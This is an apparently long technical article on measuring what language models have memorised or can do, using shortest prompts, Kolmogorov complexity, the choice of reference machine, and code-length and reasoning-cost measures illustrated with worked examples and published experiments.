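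Cooper and colleagues relaxed the rule because of a fault in the released code. It checked each token on the assumption that all the earlier ones had been generated correctly, but small numerical differences could make the actual output diverge from the text. In 11 of their 16 runs, greedy decoding failed to reproduce the text from a prompt that the code had marked as successful. They don't claim that this affected the published figures. If it did, some of the reported prompt lengths are not upper bounds, because the prompts don't reproduce the text.

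Their remedy is to run the same search with the same model on similar texts it can't have seen, and to infer memorisation only when a text scores higher than they do. Random strings and news sentences are poor comparisons for famous quotations, which are short and polished. Brunson's remark is a better comparison, but it is only one example.

### Tokens and bits

The ratio counts tokens, but an arbitrary token takes many more bits to encode than a predictable one. With Pythia's vocabulary, each token the optimiser chooses takes $\log_2 50{,}304 \approx 15.6$ bits, while a token of ordinary English may take only a few.

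Schwarzschild and colleagues' main illustration is the line "To be or not to be, that is the question." It has 12 tokens, and the search found a 4-token prompt for it, "urgesTOBE quote!", so the ratio is 3. With a vocabulary of Pythia's size, the prompt takes about 62 bits. The length of the target in bits depends on the code:

| Code for the target | Length in bits | Ratio in bits |
|---|---|---|
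| Eight bits for each of 41 characters | 328 | 5.3 |
| 15.6 bits for each token | 187 | 3.0 |
| 5 bits for each token (illustrative) | 60 | 0.96 |
| 3 bits for each token (illustrative) | 36 | 0.58 |

The token ratio corresponds to the second row, which encodes the line as though its words were in random order. The two-part count requires the length of the shortest description that doesn't use the model, which a good compressor that has never seen *Hamlet* would estimate much better. If that compressor needs less than 5.2 bits per token, the prompt is longer than the description it should replace.

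For a text that takes 3 bits per token, the prompt saves bits only if the token ratio is above 5.2. At 5 bits per token, the ratio must be above 3.1. The mean ratio for famous quotations was 1.56 even in the largest Pythia model, so most of the quotations that count as memorised were probably not compressed when measured in bits. Brunson's remark is an extreme case. At about 15 bits per token, its prompt takes over 300 bits, several times as many as 23 tokens of plain English should need. Counting bits would remove this false positive without a special rule about reused words.

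The models may still have stored the quotations. A search that minimises tokens can miss the prompt with the fewest bits, which might be one in ordinary English with more tokens. The differences between the rows of the Pythia results are also still informative, because the search and the units were the same throughout.

Schwarzschild and colleagues knew they could count bits, but they preferred tokens because a judge or a regulator can understand them. They also distrusted measures based on probabilities, which small changes to a model can shift. Their definition allows a stricter threshold than 1. They suggest, for example, using the compression achieved by another language model that certainly never trained on the text. They also tried requiring each text's ratio to exceed its compression ratio under SMAZ, a program designed for short English strings, and far fewer texts then counted as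 memorised.

### Counting from 1 to 1,000

A chat model given the prompt "count from 1 to 1000" can print all the numbers. If each number and each comma is one token, the output has 1,999 tokens, and the ratio of output to an eight-token prompt is about 250. No famous quotation has a ratio near that, but it would be odd to say that the model has memorised the sequence. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention this example in a footnote and place such prompts in a grey area outside the subject of their paper, creative work.

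The example is more serious for a definition of skill. Part of the trouble is the numerator. The sequence is long, but its shortest description is not, since one line of Python prints it:

```
print(*range(1,1001),sep=', ')
```

That is 30 characters, or 240 bits. Under the two-part count, we would compare the prompt with these 240 bits rather than with 1,999 tokens. The prompt takes about 125 bits even at the full 15.6 bits per token, so the model saves at most 115 bits, which seems about right for the ability to count.

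Even with a better numerator, a short prompt can show that the model supplies most of the answer, but not whether the answer was stored or computed. In the earlier example, a model writes a 2,400-bit program from a 60-bit prompt, with 15 bits of correction. The saving is 2,325 bits whether the model worked the program out or reproduced it from its training data.

Texts from after the training cutoff help to separate memory from skill. Compressing Brunson's remark is an error if the ratio is meant to detect memorised text. In a measure of skill, success on new material is the hoped-for result, and success that disappears on new problems suggests that the model had stored the answers.

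### Memorisation from code lengths

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, agree with Schwarzschild and colleagues that memorisation is a kind of compression, but they call prompting an inferior way to compress. They also object that a short prompt doesn't distinguish memory from generalisation. One of their examples is a training text containing a request for $2^{100}$ and the 31-digit answer. A model that can do arithmetic will produce the answer from a short question whether or not it saw that text.

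They replace the search for a prompt with the model's own probabilities, and subtract whatever general knowledge explains. Let $M$ be the model under test and $R$ a reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more data. The *unintended memorisation* of a text $x$ is the number of bits that $M$ saves when $R$ is already available:

$$\text{mem}(x) = K(x \mid R) - K(x \mid R, M)$$

Neither term is computable, so Morris and colleagues estimate them with code lengths. For the first they use $-\log_2 P_R(x)$, and for the second the shorter of the two models' code lengths. The difference is then

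$$\text{mem}(x) \approx \max\left(0,\ \log_2 \frac{P_M(x)}{P_R(x)}\right)$$

If the reference model needs a 200-bit prompt to reproduce a passage and the model under test needs only 120 bits, the model under test has memorised 80 bits of the passage. For the digits of $2^{100}$, the difference is close to zero when both models can do the arithmetic. If the reference model were worse at arithmetic, the formula would count the other model's skill as memory. The method therefore requires a reference model that has the same general abilities but has not memorised the text.

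To measure how much a model can store, Morris and colleagues trained small networks on data that left no room for generalisation. The networks had the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the data consisted of sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to encode, so a sequence takes 704. One sequence doesn't help to predict another, so any bits that a trained network saves in encoding this data must be stored in the network.

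The total amount of data stored rose with the amount of training data and then levelled off. One network with 6.86 million parameters reached about 25 million bits, the content of roughly 36,000 sequences. Across the networks, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit parameters instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision held no data. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, since a better training method might let the networks store more.

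On real text, unintended memorisation eventually fell as the dataset grew and the models learned general patterns. Morris and colleagues also gave the models the beginnings of passages and checked whether the models continued them word for word. With enough training data, the models succeeded at nearly the same rate on training passages and unseen ones. Morris and colleagues attribute all the successes at that point to generalisation. Cooper and colleagues reply that the unseen passages may have included near-copies of training text, and that failure with one way of prompting doesn't rule out success with another.

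Sometimes the two approaches agree. Morris and colleagues trained a 20-million-parameter model on 65,536 sequences of mostly English web text, including a passage in Japanese. A single token made the model reproduce the whole passage. Each sequence was 64 tokens long, so the passage was about 60 times as long as the prompt. The prompt carries roughly 16 bits, so the saving is also large when measured in bits.

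Other measurements suggest that 3.6 bits per parameter is not a universal constant. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter, based on invented facts rather than random strings. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) follows Morris and colleagues' method for adapters, and reports 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. Adapters are small sets of extra parameters trained on top of a finished model. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a similar experiment on another family of networks gave 0.78.

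Even a rough limit on storage helps in judging skill. The network that held 25 million bits could store the savings on about 10,800 programs, at 2,325 bits each. If a network of that size saved as much per program on 100,000 unrelated programs, storing those savings one by one would take more than nine times its measured capacity. Storage would then be an unlikely explanation, although the measured capacity is only a lower bound. With only a few hundred programs, the network could store all the savings, so the limit would not rule out storage.

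## One text, two models: the choice of reference machine

A count of bits always depends on the machine. Wayne Gretzky's line needed a 14-token prompt on Llama 2 13B, and another model might need five tokens or thirty. The factoring program takes 256 bits in Python, but it would be much longer in C, which has no built-in arithmetic for 600-digit numbers. For universal machines, the *invariance theorem* limits how much the count can change from one machine to another.

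### The invariance theorem

Let $U$ and $V$ be two universal machines, meaning that each can run any program if it also receives a suitable interpreter. Then there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string $x$,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

The proof uses an interpreter $t$, written in $U$'s language, that runs $V$'s programs. If $r$ is the shortest program that prints $x$ on $V$, then $t$ followed by $r$ prints $x$ on $U$, so $K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + \ell(t)$. An interpreter in the opposite direction gives the other half of the inequality. Neither interpreter depends on $x$, so one constant works for all strings. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the proof for LISP and Java, and doubles each compiler's length to allow for marking where it ends.

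Kolmogorov expected translators between reasonable machines to add hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, according to *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025). His example was the text of *War and Peace*, which takes millions of bits, so a few hundred hardly matter. Levin wanted a constant of only tens of bits, because complexity often appears as an exponent, where each extra bit doubles the result. He proposed a specific machine for this, but Bauwens and colleagues write that nobody seems to have used it since.

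Translators between real programming languages are longer. John Tromp designed a minimal language whose interpreter takes 232 bits when written in the language itself. In C, the interpreter takes 650 bytes, or 5,200 bits, according to the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs. For everyday languages, Bauwens and colleagues suggest 10,000 to 100,000 bits, since an interpreter for a language like Pascal could once fit into several kilobytes.

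Elmoznino and colleagues call worries about the choice of language "often overblown" because the constant is bounded, which is fair for large datasets. But the request in the worked example was only 60 bits long, and with a constant of 5,200 bits, we can't tell whether a 60-bit prompt is better than a 400-bit one. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which deals with short sequences, treats the choice of machine as a fundamental problem for the same reason.

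The theorem is more useful for a large class of problems. A saving is the difference between two complexities, so a change of machine can alter it by up to the combined length of both translators, say 200,000 bits. That is far more than the 2,325 bits that a model saved on a single program. If it saved as much on each of 1,000 unrelated programs, though, the change could alter the total by at most 9 per cent. (Any time limit would also have to be looser, because translated programs run more slowly.)

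### A machine with the answer built in

These figures assume ordinary programming languages, but a universal machine need not resemble one. The 300-character program from the worked example has no description shorter than 2,400 bits on the original reference machine. An altered machine could print that program when the input is 1 and, when the input starts with 0, run the rest as an ordinary program. It would still be universal, because it could do everything the original could with one extra bit of input, but the 300-character program's complexity would now be one bit.

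*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a machine of this type, and Milovanov's *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings* (2026) uses a similar design in a proof. The invariance theorem still holds for the altered machine, but the constant is at least 2,399 bits because the old machine can simulate the altered one only with a translator that includes the solution.

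A more selective change to the machine can favour one model. We can make the input 1 produce the solution only if the machine has also received the weights of model A. The solution's complexity without a model stays at about 2,400 bits, but the two-part count for A is one bit, even if A outputs only blanks. Other models don't benefit. If we build in a program that solves a whole class of problems, A is credited with the whole skill, even if it can't solve any of them.

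*Legg–Hutter intelligence*, an earlier measure of ability, has the same weakness. It scores an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighting an environment of complexity $K$ by $2^{-K}$. The simplest environments dominate the score, and the choice of machine determines which ones are simplest. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) concludes that this makes the measure "entirely subjective".

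One defence is to allow only machines with a short interpreter in some standard language. This excludes the altered machine, because its interpreter has to contain the solution. But the standard language is itself a choice of reference machine, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. A more practical defence is to fix the machine before anyone writes the problems. A released version of Python with its libraries can't contain solutions tailored to next year's problems.

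### The model as the machine

Cosma's measure, the strict reading of the two-part count, makes the language model itself the reference machine. The machine $f$ includes the weights, the tokenizer, the decoding rule and the *chat template*, which is fixed text that the software puts around the user's words to mark whose turn it is, often with standing instructions. The *prompting complexity* of a text $t$ is

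$$\Psi_f(t) = \min\{\ell(p) : p \text{ is plausible and } f(p) = t\}$$

An approximate version, *soft prompting complexity*, accepts any output within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the target, for some chosen measure of distance $d$:

$$\Psi^{\varepsilon}_{f,d}(t) = \min\{\ell(p) : p \text{ is plausible and } d(f(p), t) \le \varepsilon\}$$

*Behavioural prompting complexity* replaces the target text with a set $B$ of acceptable outputs:

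$$\Psi_f(B) = \min\{\ell(p) : p \text{ is plausible and } f(p) \in B\}$$

The exact version is the special case where $\varepsilon$ is zero or $B$ contains only $t$. Cosma also defines a *prompting distance*, which compares two texts by their shortest prompts.

In the worked example, the 60-bit prompt left one character wrong, so it fails under the exact version. It passes under an approximate version that tolerates one wrong character, even if the error stops the program from running, and the bits needed to correct the error aren't counted. The behavioural version is the closest of the three to what people mean by skill. If $B$ is the set of programs that pass the tests, the broken program doesn't qualify, but a working one does even if it looks nothing like the original.

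The approximate version can detect effects that an all-or-nothing test misses. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* tried short prompts with four models on 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. The models solved no more problems with the short prompts than without them, but their first error came later in the answer. *Prompt Minimization* (2026) tries to shorten long prompts while keeping the output nearly the same, a practical task related to the approximate measure.

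Restricting the measure to plausible (human-readable) prompts keeps it close to how people use models and excludes much of what an optimiser finds. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) reports that optimised prompts consist mainly of punctuation and nouns that are rare in training data. The prompt "urgesTOBE quote!", for example, would probably not count as plausible.

The drawback is that somebody has to decide what is plausible, and a strict judge could exclude good prompts. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) studied models that predict binary sequences and found that the best prompt can look atypical of the task because of biases in the pretraining data. It may be impossible to see why such a prompt works without knowing that data.

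### Computability in exchange for invariance

The measure becomes computable when the model is the reference machine. A model has a finite context window, the number of tokens it can handle at once. There are therefore finitely many prompts, and every run ends by the time the window is full. Trying every prompt in order of length will either find the shortest one that works or show that there is none.

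This is possible only in principle. Pass notes that the known method is to enumerate all the prompts, which takes exponential time. Even trying only the roughly $2^{60}$ plausible prompts of up to 60 bits, at a million a second, would take more than 36,000 years.

However, the invariance theorem no longer applies. Its proof requires a translator, which here would be a prompt that makes model A behave exactly like model B. If B has a billion parameters of 16 bits each, its weights take 16 billion bits, nearly a thousand times what fits in a million-token context window at 16.6 bits per token. Even if the weights fit, A would still have to carry out B's calculations correctly.

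*Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu et al.) proves that there is a finite transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. Translators do exist for such a model, but it needs unlimited room for prompts and intermediate work, and the proof does not show that any model trained on text can do this.

Without a translator, a text that one model prints from a short prompt can require a long prompt on another model, or be impossible for it to print. If B's vocabulary contains no Georgian letters, for example, no prompt will make it print a Georgian sentence. In ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, every string has a program that prints it, because a program can contain the string itself.

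Cosma gives the example of Alice and Bob, who use the same model to expand rough notes into polished emails. Since they share the model, the useful information in a long email is in the short note it was expanded from. If Bob switched to another model, Alice's note might expand into quite a different email.

### One program, two models

Suppose the target text is the 300-character program, and a 90-character English request makes model A print it. Model B gets the same request. Their tokenizers have vocabularies of 100,000 and 32,000 tokens and split the sentence differently. (All the figures for A and B are illustrative.)

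| Measure of the same request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 20 | 26 |
| Bits at full price per token | 332 | 389 |
| Bits at eight per character | 720 | 720 |
| Bits under one outside compressor | 60 | 60 |

The user typed the same words each time, so the differences in the first two rows come entirely from the tokenizers. The remaining figures use an outside compressor to remove these differences.

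B does not print the program in response to this request. It needs a 400-bit request, which is 340 bits longer than A's. But 40 of those 400 bits are an instruction to reply with code only, which A's chat template already includes and B's does not. Giving both models the same template reduces the gap to 300 bits.

| Settings | Model A | Model B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own template, greedy decoding | 60 | 400 | 340 |
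| Neither template has the instruction | 100 | 400 | 300 |
| Both templates have the instruction | 60 | 360 | 300 |
| The same, with a repetition penalty | 410 | 380 | −30 |

Pass allows any fixed background text to count as part of the reference model, so a template can do much more than this. If A's template contained the whole program, a few words would make A print it, which is the built-in solution again.

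The last row changes the decoding rule. A *repetition penalty* lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared in the output. The target program uses i as the counter in three loops, but with the penalty both models switch to j and k in the later loops. If A needs a long instruction to keep using i and B needs only a short one, their order reverses, even though neither model's weights have changed.

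Under the behavioural version, the totals here remain 60 and 360 bits despite the penalty, because a program with different counters still passes the tests. Random sampling causes a more basic problem, because a prompt then has no single output. The random seed would have to become part of the machine, unless we treat the sampler's random bits as the program, as Pass does.

Two texts can therefore be compared safely on the same model as long as the settings stay fixed. Comparing models requires a common code for the prompts and the same template and decoding rule. A 300-bit gap is more likely than a 30-bit gap to persist when the settings change, but no theorem guarantees that it will.

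Real models are similarly sensitive. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) treats it as established that prompts optimised for one model do worse on another, and that neutral formatting changes can alter rankings. The relative difficulty of tasks may be more stable. *LLM Complexity* (2026) proposes a measure of how hard a task is for models to reason through. It reports consistently high correlations when the prompt asks for brevity or omits the request for step-by-step reasoning, as well as strong agreement between models. However, the measure concerns reasoning difficulty rather than prompt length, so it is only indirect evidence that prompting complexity would rank tasks consistently.

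### Is dependence on the model a defect?

Someone testing a system before release wants to know what users can get from it by typing. The template and decoding rule affect this, so the measure should include them. Pass similarly argues that one particular process is "the natural reference machine" for asking what an input contributed to it, and Cosma's measure is non-universal by design.

Suppose a regulator sets a single threshold for all models, counting a model as capable of a task if a prompt of under 100 bits is enough. A's request takes 60, 332 or 720 bits depending on the code, so the choice of code determines whether A counts as capable. To avoid the label, a developer could also add an obstructive instruction to the template that users would need another 50 bits to override.

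One compromise is to fix a public code for prompts, use the same template and decoding rule wherever possible, and report only differences between models. If $L$ is the length of a prompt under the shared code, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shortest prompts that work for the two models, the reported figure is

$$D = L(p_B) - L(p_A)$$

Any fixed overhead, such as a marker for the end of the prompt, cancels out of $D$. If a second code gives every prompt a length within $c$ bits of the first, each minimum changes by at most $c$, so $D$ changes by at most $2c$. This restores a form of invariance to the choice of code, but not to the choice of models. The guaranteed bound $c$ may again be thousands of bits, but measuring the same prompts with several compressors shows how much the results differ in practice.

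People would still have to agree on the code. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* includes even the separators and the rules for cutting off long texts in its public protocol. Bauwens and colleagues raise the same issue about using language models to judge statistical evidence, since everyone would have to accept the same model and training data.

Some biases don't cancel out. Suppose A responds best to English and B to French, and the compressor was trained mostly on English. It might encode A's English prompt in 60 bits and an equally informative French prompt for B in 90, which would make B look 30 bits worse than it is. If no prompt works for B, the difference can't be calculated.

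The difference in prompt length between two models also does not show whether either model has the skill. A gap of 340 bits could separate prompts of 60 and 400 bits, both far shorter than the 2,400-bit solution, or prompts of 2,060 and 2,400 bits, which save little or nothing. Reporting how much shorter each prompt is than the solution, with both measured under the same code, would distinguish the two cases.

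## The probability of an answer as a substitute for its shortest description

Nobody can try every 60-bit prompt, but anyone with access to a model's token probabilities can quickly calculate the probability that it writes a given answer. Many measurements therefore replace the shortest description with the answer's code length, which is the negative base-two logarithm of that probability. Pass gives a careful justification for this substitution. In Cosma's measure, the prompt is the program and the model is the machine. Pass instead treats the prompt as part of the machine, and the program is the random choices that determine which tokens the model writes.

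### Random numbers as programs

Suppose a model answers with one word, and gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "no" 0.3 and "maybe" 0.2. To sample an answer, a computer can draw a random number between 0 and 1. Numbers below 0.5 mean "yes", numbers from 0.5 to 0.8 mean "no", and the rest mean "maybe". For a longer answer, the computer divides the interval containing the number in proportion to the next token's probabilities, and repeats this until it reaches the end marker. A single random number, written to enough digits, therefore determines the whole text. Each possible answer has its own interval, whose width is the answer's probability.

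The first few binary digits of the number can serve as a program. The digits 10 stand for every number that starts 0.10 in binary, from 0.5 up to 0.75. All of those numbers give "no", so the program 10 makes the model answer "no" whatever digits follow. The single digit 1 is not enough to specify "no", because it covers 0.5 to 1, which includes numbers that give "maybe". Arithmetic coding runs the same procedure in reverse. The compressor finds the interval that belongs to a text and stores a short binary fraction that lies inside it.

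A program of $m$ digits covers an interval of width $2^{-m}$, which has to fit inside the answer's interval. An answer with probability $P$ therefore needs at least $-\log_2 P$ digits. It may need slightly more, because the programs' intervals start only at multiples of $2^{-m}$ and may not line up with the answer's interval. Pass shows that the excess is always less than two bits:

$$-\log_2 P \;\le\; \text{program length} \;<\; -\log_2 P + 2$$

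We can see why by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into equal cells of width $s$, where $s$ is a power of one half and $P/4 < s \le P/2$. The first cell boundary inside the answer's interval is less than $s$ from the interval's left end, so the cell that starts there ends less than $2s$ from the left end. Since $2s \le P$, the whole cell lies inside the interval. The program for that cell has $-\log_2 s$ digits, which is less than $-\log_2 P + 2$ because $s > P/4$.

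For an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000, $-\log_2 P$ is 9.97, so the program has 10 or 11 digits. Ten are enough if the answer's interval runs from 0.5 to 0.501, because the ten-digit cell that starts at 0.5 ends at about 0.50098. If the interval runs from 0.3 to 0.301, every ten-digit cell that overlaps it extends past one end, so the program needs eleven.

Code length is a success rate expressed in bits. An answer that the model gives half the time takes one bit to encode, one it gives once in 1,000 tries takes about ten, and one it gives once in a million tries takes about twenty.

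It also gives an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* states the general rule that, for any computable probability distribution $P$, $K(x)$ is at most $-\log_2 P(x) + K(P)$, apart from small terms. In the two-part count the model is already given, so the second term disappears, and the code length can replace the length of the correcting program:

$$\ell(p) - \log_2 P_M(z \mid p, q)$$

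### How much a prompt is worth

Pass uses code length to value prompts. The *value* of a prompt $p$ for a target text $z$ is the number of bits it saves:

$$V(p, z) = L(z) - L(z \mid p)$$

Here $L$ is the code length under the model $M$, where $M$ includes any fixed background such as the problem statement. If the prompt is a hint that raises the probability of an answer from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4, the code length drops from 9.97 bits to 2, so the hint is worth 7.97 bits. A value of $b$ bits means the prompt makes the answer $2^b$ times as likely. The calculation needs only $2(n+1)$ probabilities for a text of $n$ tokens, because each token and the end marker need one probability with the prompt and one without it.

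A prompt's value doesn't account for its length, so a prompt that contains the whole answer has a high value, and value alone doesn't measure skill. In the two-part count, adding a prompt helps only if its value exceeds its length. A 5-bit hint that saves 8 bits on the answer lowers the total by 3 bits.

With unlimited time and a universal machine, a prompt could never save many more bits than it contains. Pass points out that this limit does not apply to a fixed model, where one token can raise the log-probability of a long text by hundreds of bits, much as a short key can decrypt a long message. The savings can also be very negative, because a model may be unable to ignore a misleading prompt, whereas a universal machine can ignore a useless input using a small, fixed number of extra bits.

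Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, had already used nearly the same quantity to estimate how much of a text comes from its human author. They divide the number of bits the prompt saves by the output's code length without the prompt. A prompt that saves 8 bits out of 10 therefore scores 0.8, while one that saves 100 bits out of 1,000 scores only 0.1, even though it increases the output's probability far more.

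To test the score, Xie and colleagues took 2,000 texts from each of four fields: paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. Language models then polished the full text or wrote a new one from a summary, a title or (except for poems) a subject. The scores generally fell as the human input became less informative. Three annotators also judged which example in each of 1,500 pairs contained more human contribution. Their judgements matched the scores for 95.93 per cent of the pairs, but the scores in every pair differed by more than 0.1, so the figure leaves out the close cases.

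### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The probability of the answer depends on the reasoning the model happened to write, and a hint may help mainly by making that reasoning shorter. If we compared the answer's probability with and without a hint only after the model had reasoned at length, a hint that saved an hour of work could appear to make little difference.

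Pass therefore adds a charge for reasoning, based on Levin's $Kt$. Let $y$ be the problem with or without the hint, $H$ one sampled chain of reasoning, and $H_{\le t}$ its first $t$ tokens. If $\kappa(t)$ is the cost of an attempt that uses $t$ tokens of reasoning, the complexity of the answer for that chain is

$$\min_t \bigl[ -\log_2 P_M(z \mid y, H_{\le t}) + \log_2 \kappa(t) \bigr]$$

The minimum picks the best point at which to stop reasoning and answer. In this invented example, the cost is simply the number of reasoning tokens:

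| Attempt | Reasoning tokens | Probability of the answer | Bits for the answer | Bits for reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint, stop early | 50 | 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 5.6 | 15.6 |
| No hint, reason at length | 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| With the hint | 60 | 1 in 2 | 1 | 5.9 | 6.9 |

Without the hint, reasoning for 1,000 tokens is better than stopping at 50. The hint saves about 4.1 bits compared with reasoning for 1,000 tokens without it, even though the final probability is one half in both cases.

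These totals correspond to numbers of tokens. Suppose we keep the reasoning fixed and sample the answer repeatedly until the right one appears, using $\kappa(t)$ tokens per attempt. The right answer has a probability of one half, so this takes two attempts on average, and the expected number of tokens is 2,000 without the hint and 120 with it. The ratio is 16.7, or $2^{4.1}$.

A single chain of reasoning may be unusually lucky or unlucky, so Pass samples many and takes the median complexity. The value of a prompt is then the median without it minus the median with it. A value of $b$ bits means that the median effort needed to reproduce the answer is $2^b$ times as high without the prompt. The median is convenient because raising two to the power of each complexity keeps them in the same order, so the median effort is exactly two to the power of the median complexity, which is not generally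 true of averages.

This measure is somewhat artificial, because a user who asks a model the same question again normally gets new reasoning as well as a new answer, and because choosing the best place to stop requires knowing the answer in advance. Under Pass's theorem, with 64 runs on each side, there is at least a 97.6 per cent chance that both sample medians lie between the true 30th and 70th percentiles, but the estimate could still be far off if those percentiles are many bits apart.

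### Hints for word problems

Pass tried the measure on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems with worked solutions. From 100 randomly chosen problems, Pass kept the first twelve whose solutions had at least three steps. In one problem, 300 birds visit a lake on the first day, the number doubles on the second day, and it falls by 200 on the third. The total over the three days is 1,300. The hint was the first step of the worked solution, which for this problem was that the number had doubled to 600.

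Pass ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, 64 times with the hint and 64 times without it on each problem, for a total of 1,536 runs. The hint appeared at the start of the model's own reasoning, as though the model had written it. In a preliminary comparison, putting the hint in the user's message had much less effect. For every possible stopping point, Pass calculated the probability that the model would give the correct number if it had to answer there. Generating a token counted 32 times as much as reading one.

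Pass compared the results at the 20th percentile, the median and the 80th percentile of the runs. For six of the twelve problems, the hint had a positive value at all three. But if the model had to answer immediately, the hint made the correct answer less likely for five of those six problems and only slightly more likely for the sixth. The hint helped by reducing the number of tokens of reasoning the model needed to reach a high probability of the correct answer. A measure based on the immediate probability, like that of Xie and colleagues, could therefore give a helpful hint a negative value.

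Pass repeated the calculation with reasoning counted at the lower rate used for reading, to see whether the hints did more than save time. For several of the six problems, the hint's value fell almost to zero, which suggests that the model would have reached the answer without it. For the others, a substantial advantage remained, so the hint probably steered the reasoning in a better direction.

On the other six problems, the hints hurt, made little difference, or had mixed effects, in some cases helping at one end of the distribution and hurting at the other. A correct step from a human solution does not necessarily help a particular model.

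The experiment shows that counting the reasoning can reverse the verdict on a hint, but not how often this happens. Twelve problems are too few to estimate that, and the five reversals come from a group that Pass selected because the hints helped. The problems also come from the dataset's public training portion, so the model may have seen some of them before.

### Rare successes

Suppose one chain of reasoning in 1,000 makes the right answer certain, and all the others leave it with a probability of $2^{-30}$. In the median run, the answer takes 30 bits to encode. But its average probability across runs is about 1 in 1,000, or about 10 bits, and someone who can check answers could probably find the right one by running the model a few thousand times.

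Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, propose a measure that suits such a user. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that a run finds a verified answer within $t$ steps. If we stop every run at $t$ steps and start again, we need $1/F(t)$ runs on average. The search cost is the expected number of steps with the best cutoff:

$$\inf_{t \ge 1} \frac{t}{F(t)}$$

If each chain of reasoning in the example takes 100 tokens, the search takes $100/0.001 = 100{,}000$ tokens. The median in Pass's measure corresponds to about $100 \times 2^{30}$, or 100 billion tokens, because it assumes we keep a typical chain of reasoning and resample only the answer.

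The cutoff prevents a few endless runs from dominating the result. If a model normally answers within 1,000 steps but has a 1 per cent chance of running forever, its average running time is infinite, but its search time with a 1,000-step cutoff is about 1,010 steps. Achille and Soatto note that the user doesn't need to know the best cutoff, since standard restart schedules come within a logarithmic factor of the optimal search time.

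For a single successful path, their measure is the path's length divided by its probability. Dividing by the probability prevents a lucky guess from counting as skill. Suppose the task is to find an $n$-bit password, and a program guesses the first $k$ bits at random and then tries every possibility for the rest. If the guess is right, the search takes at most $2^{n-k}$ steps. The guess is right with probability $2^{-k}$, so the worst-case ratio is $2^n$ for every $k$.

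Achille and Soatto also measure a prompt's effect by the number of bits it saves in describing a given chain of reasoning. Their formula is the same as Pass's value without the penalty for reasoning. They interpret the saving as a speed-up, in which ten relevant bits in a prompt can make the search about 1,024 times faster. A prompt that specifies every step of the solution removes the need to search, leaving only the steps to carry out.

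Pass relates the two measures when a verifier is available. Instead of the median, we can use the lowest-cost fraction $\delta$ of runs and add $\log_2(1/\delta)$ bits for their rarity. Choosing the best $\delta$ gives exactly the logarithm of Achille and Soatto's search cost. Pass still prefers a fixed percentile, because the best $\delta$ may be so small that estimating the search cost would take exponentially many samples. In the example, 64 runs would usually miss the 1-in-1,000 success.

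That is a good reason to report the median, but a model may still have a skill that is hard to measure. The amount of search needed seems the better measure when someone can check the answers and try again, but the typical run matters more when users get one answer and can't check it.

### Greedy decoding and the 132-bit answer

Suppose a model's greedy output is 100 tokens long, and each token has a probability of 0.4, more than any alternative. The code length is

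$$100 \times \log_2 \frac{1}{0.4} \approx 132 \text{ bits}$$

With random sampling, the model would produce this exact text about once in $10^{40}$ attempts, but with greedy decoding it produces the text every time. A short program that runs the model greedily can therefore print the text, so the text's true complexity given the model and prompt is only a small constant. The code length is still a valid upper bound, but it is too high by close to 132 bits.

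The reverse can also happen. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.45 to the correct last digit of a sum and 0.55 to a wrong digit. The correct digit takes only 1.15 bits to encode, but greedy decoding never produces it.

Rescaling the probabilities widens the disagreement. Most models have a *temperature* setting that makes the probabilities more or less equal without changing their order. In the 100-token example, suppose that each token has two alternatives with a probability of 0.3 each. Then the setting has this effect:

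| Temperature | Probability of each chosen token | Code length of the text in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 116 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 132 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 145 |

The greedy output is the same in every row, so a developer could lower the code length from 132 bits to 15 without changing any greedy answer. Users who sample at that temperature, however, would see the text much more often.

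Top-p, a common sampling setting, can make the code length infinite. It discards the least likely tokens by setting their probability to zero, so a correct solution that contains even one of them also gets a probability of zero. Pass turned top-p off for the GSM8K experiment.

A better description of a greedy model's answer would list only the places where the answer departs from the model's first choice. For the 100-token text, the list is empty. The first worked example takes this approach, using 15 bits to correct one wrong character. The difference matters less when the saving is large. If a 60-bit prompt leads to the 100-token text, and the text would take 2,400 bits to describe without the model, adding 132 bits brings the total to 192, and the model still clearly has the skill.

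### A thousand correct proofs

A theorem usually has many correct proofs. Suppose there are 1,000 that the model could write, each with a probability of $2^{-30}$. A benchmark that scores the model on one reference proof gives a code length of 30 bits, or a success rate of one in a billion. The model's chance of writing any correct proof is

$$1{,}000 \times 2^{-30} \approx 2^{-20}$$

which is about one in a million. Scoring the reference proof overstates the difficulty by ten bits, a factor of 1,000.

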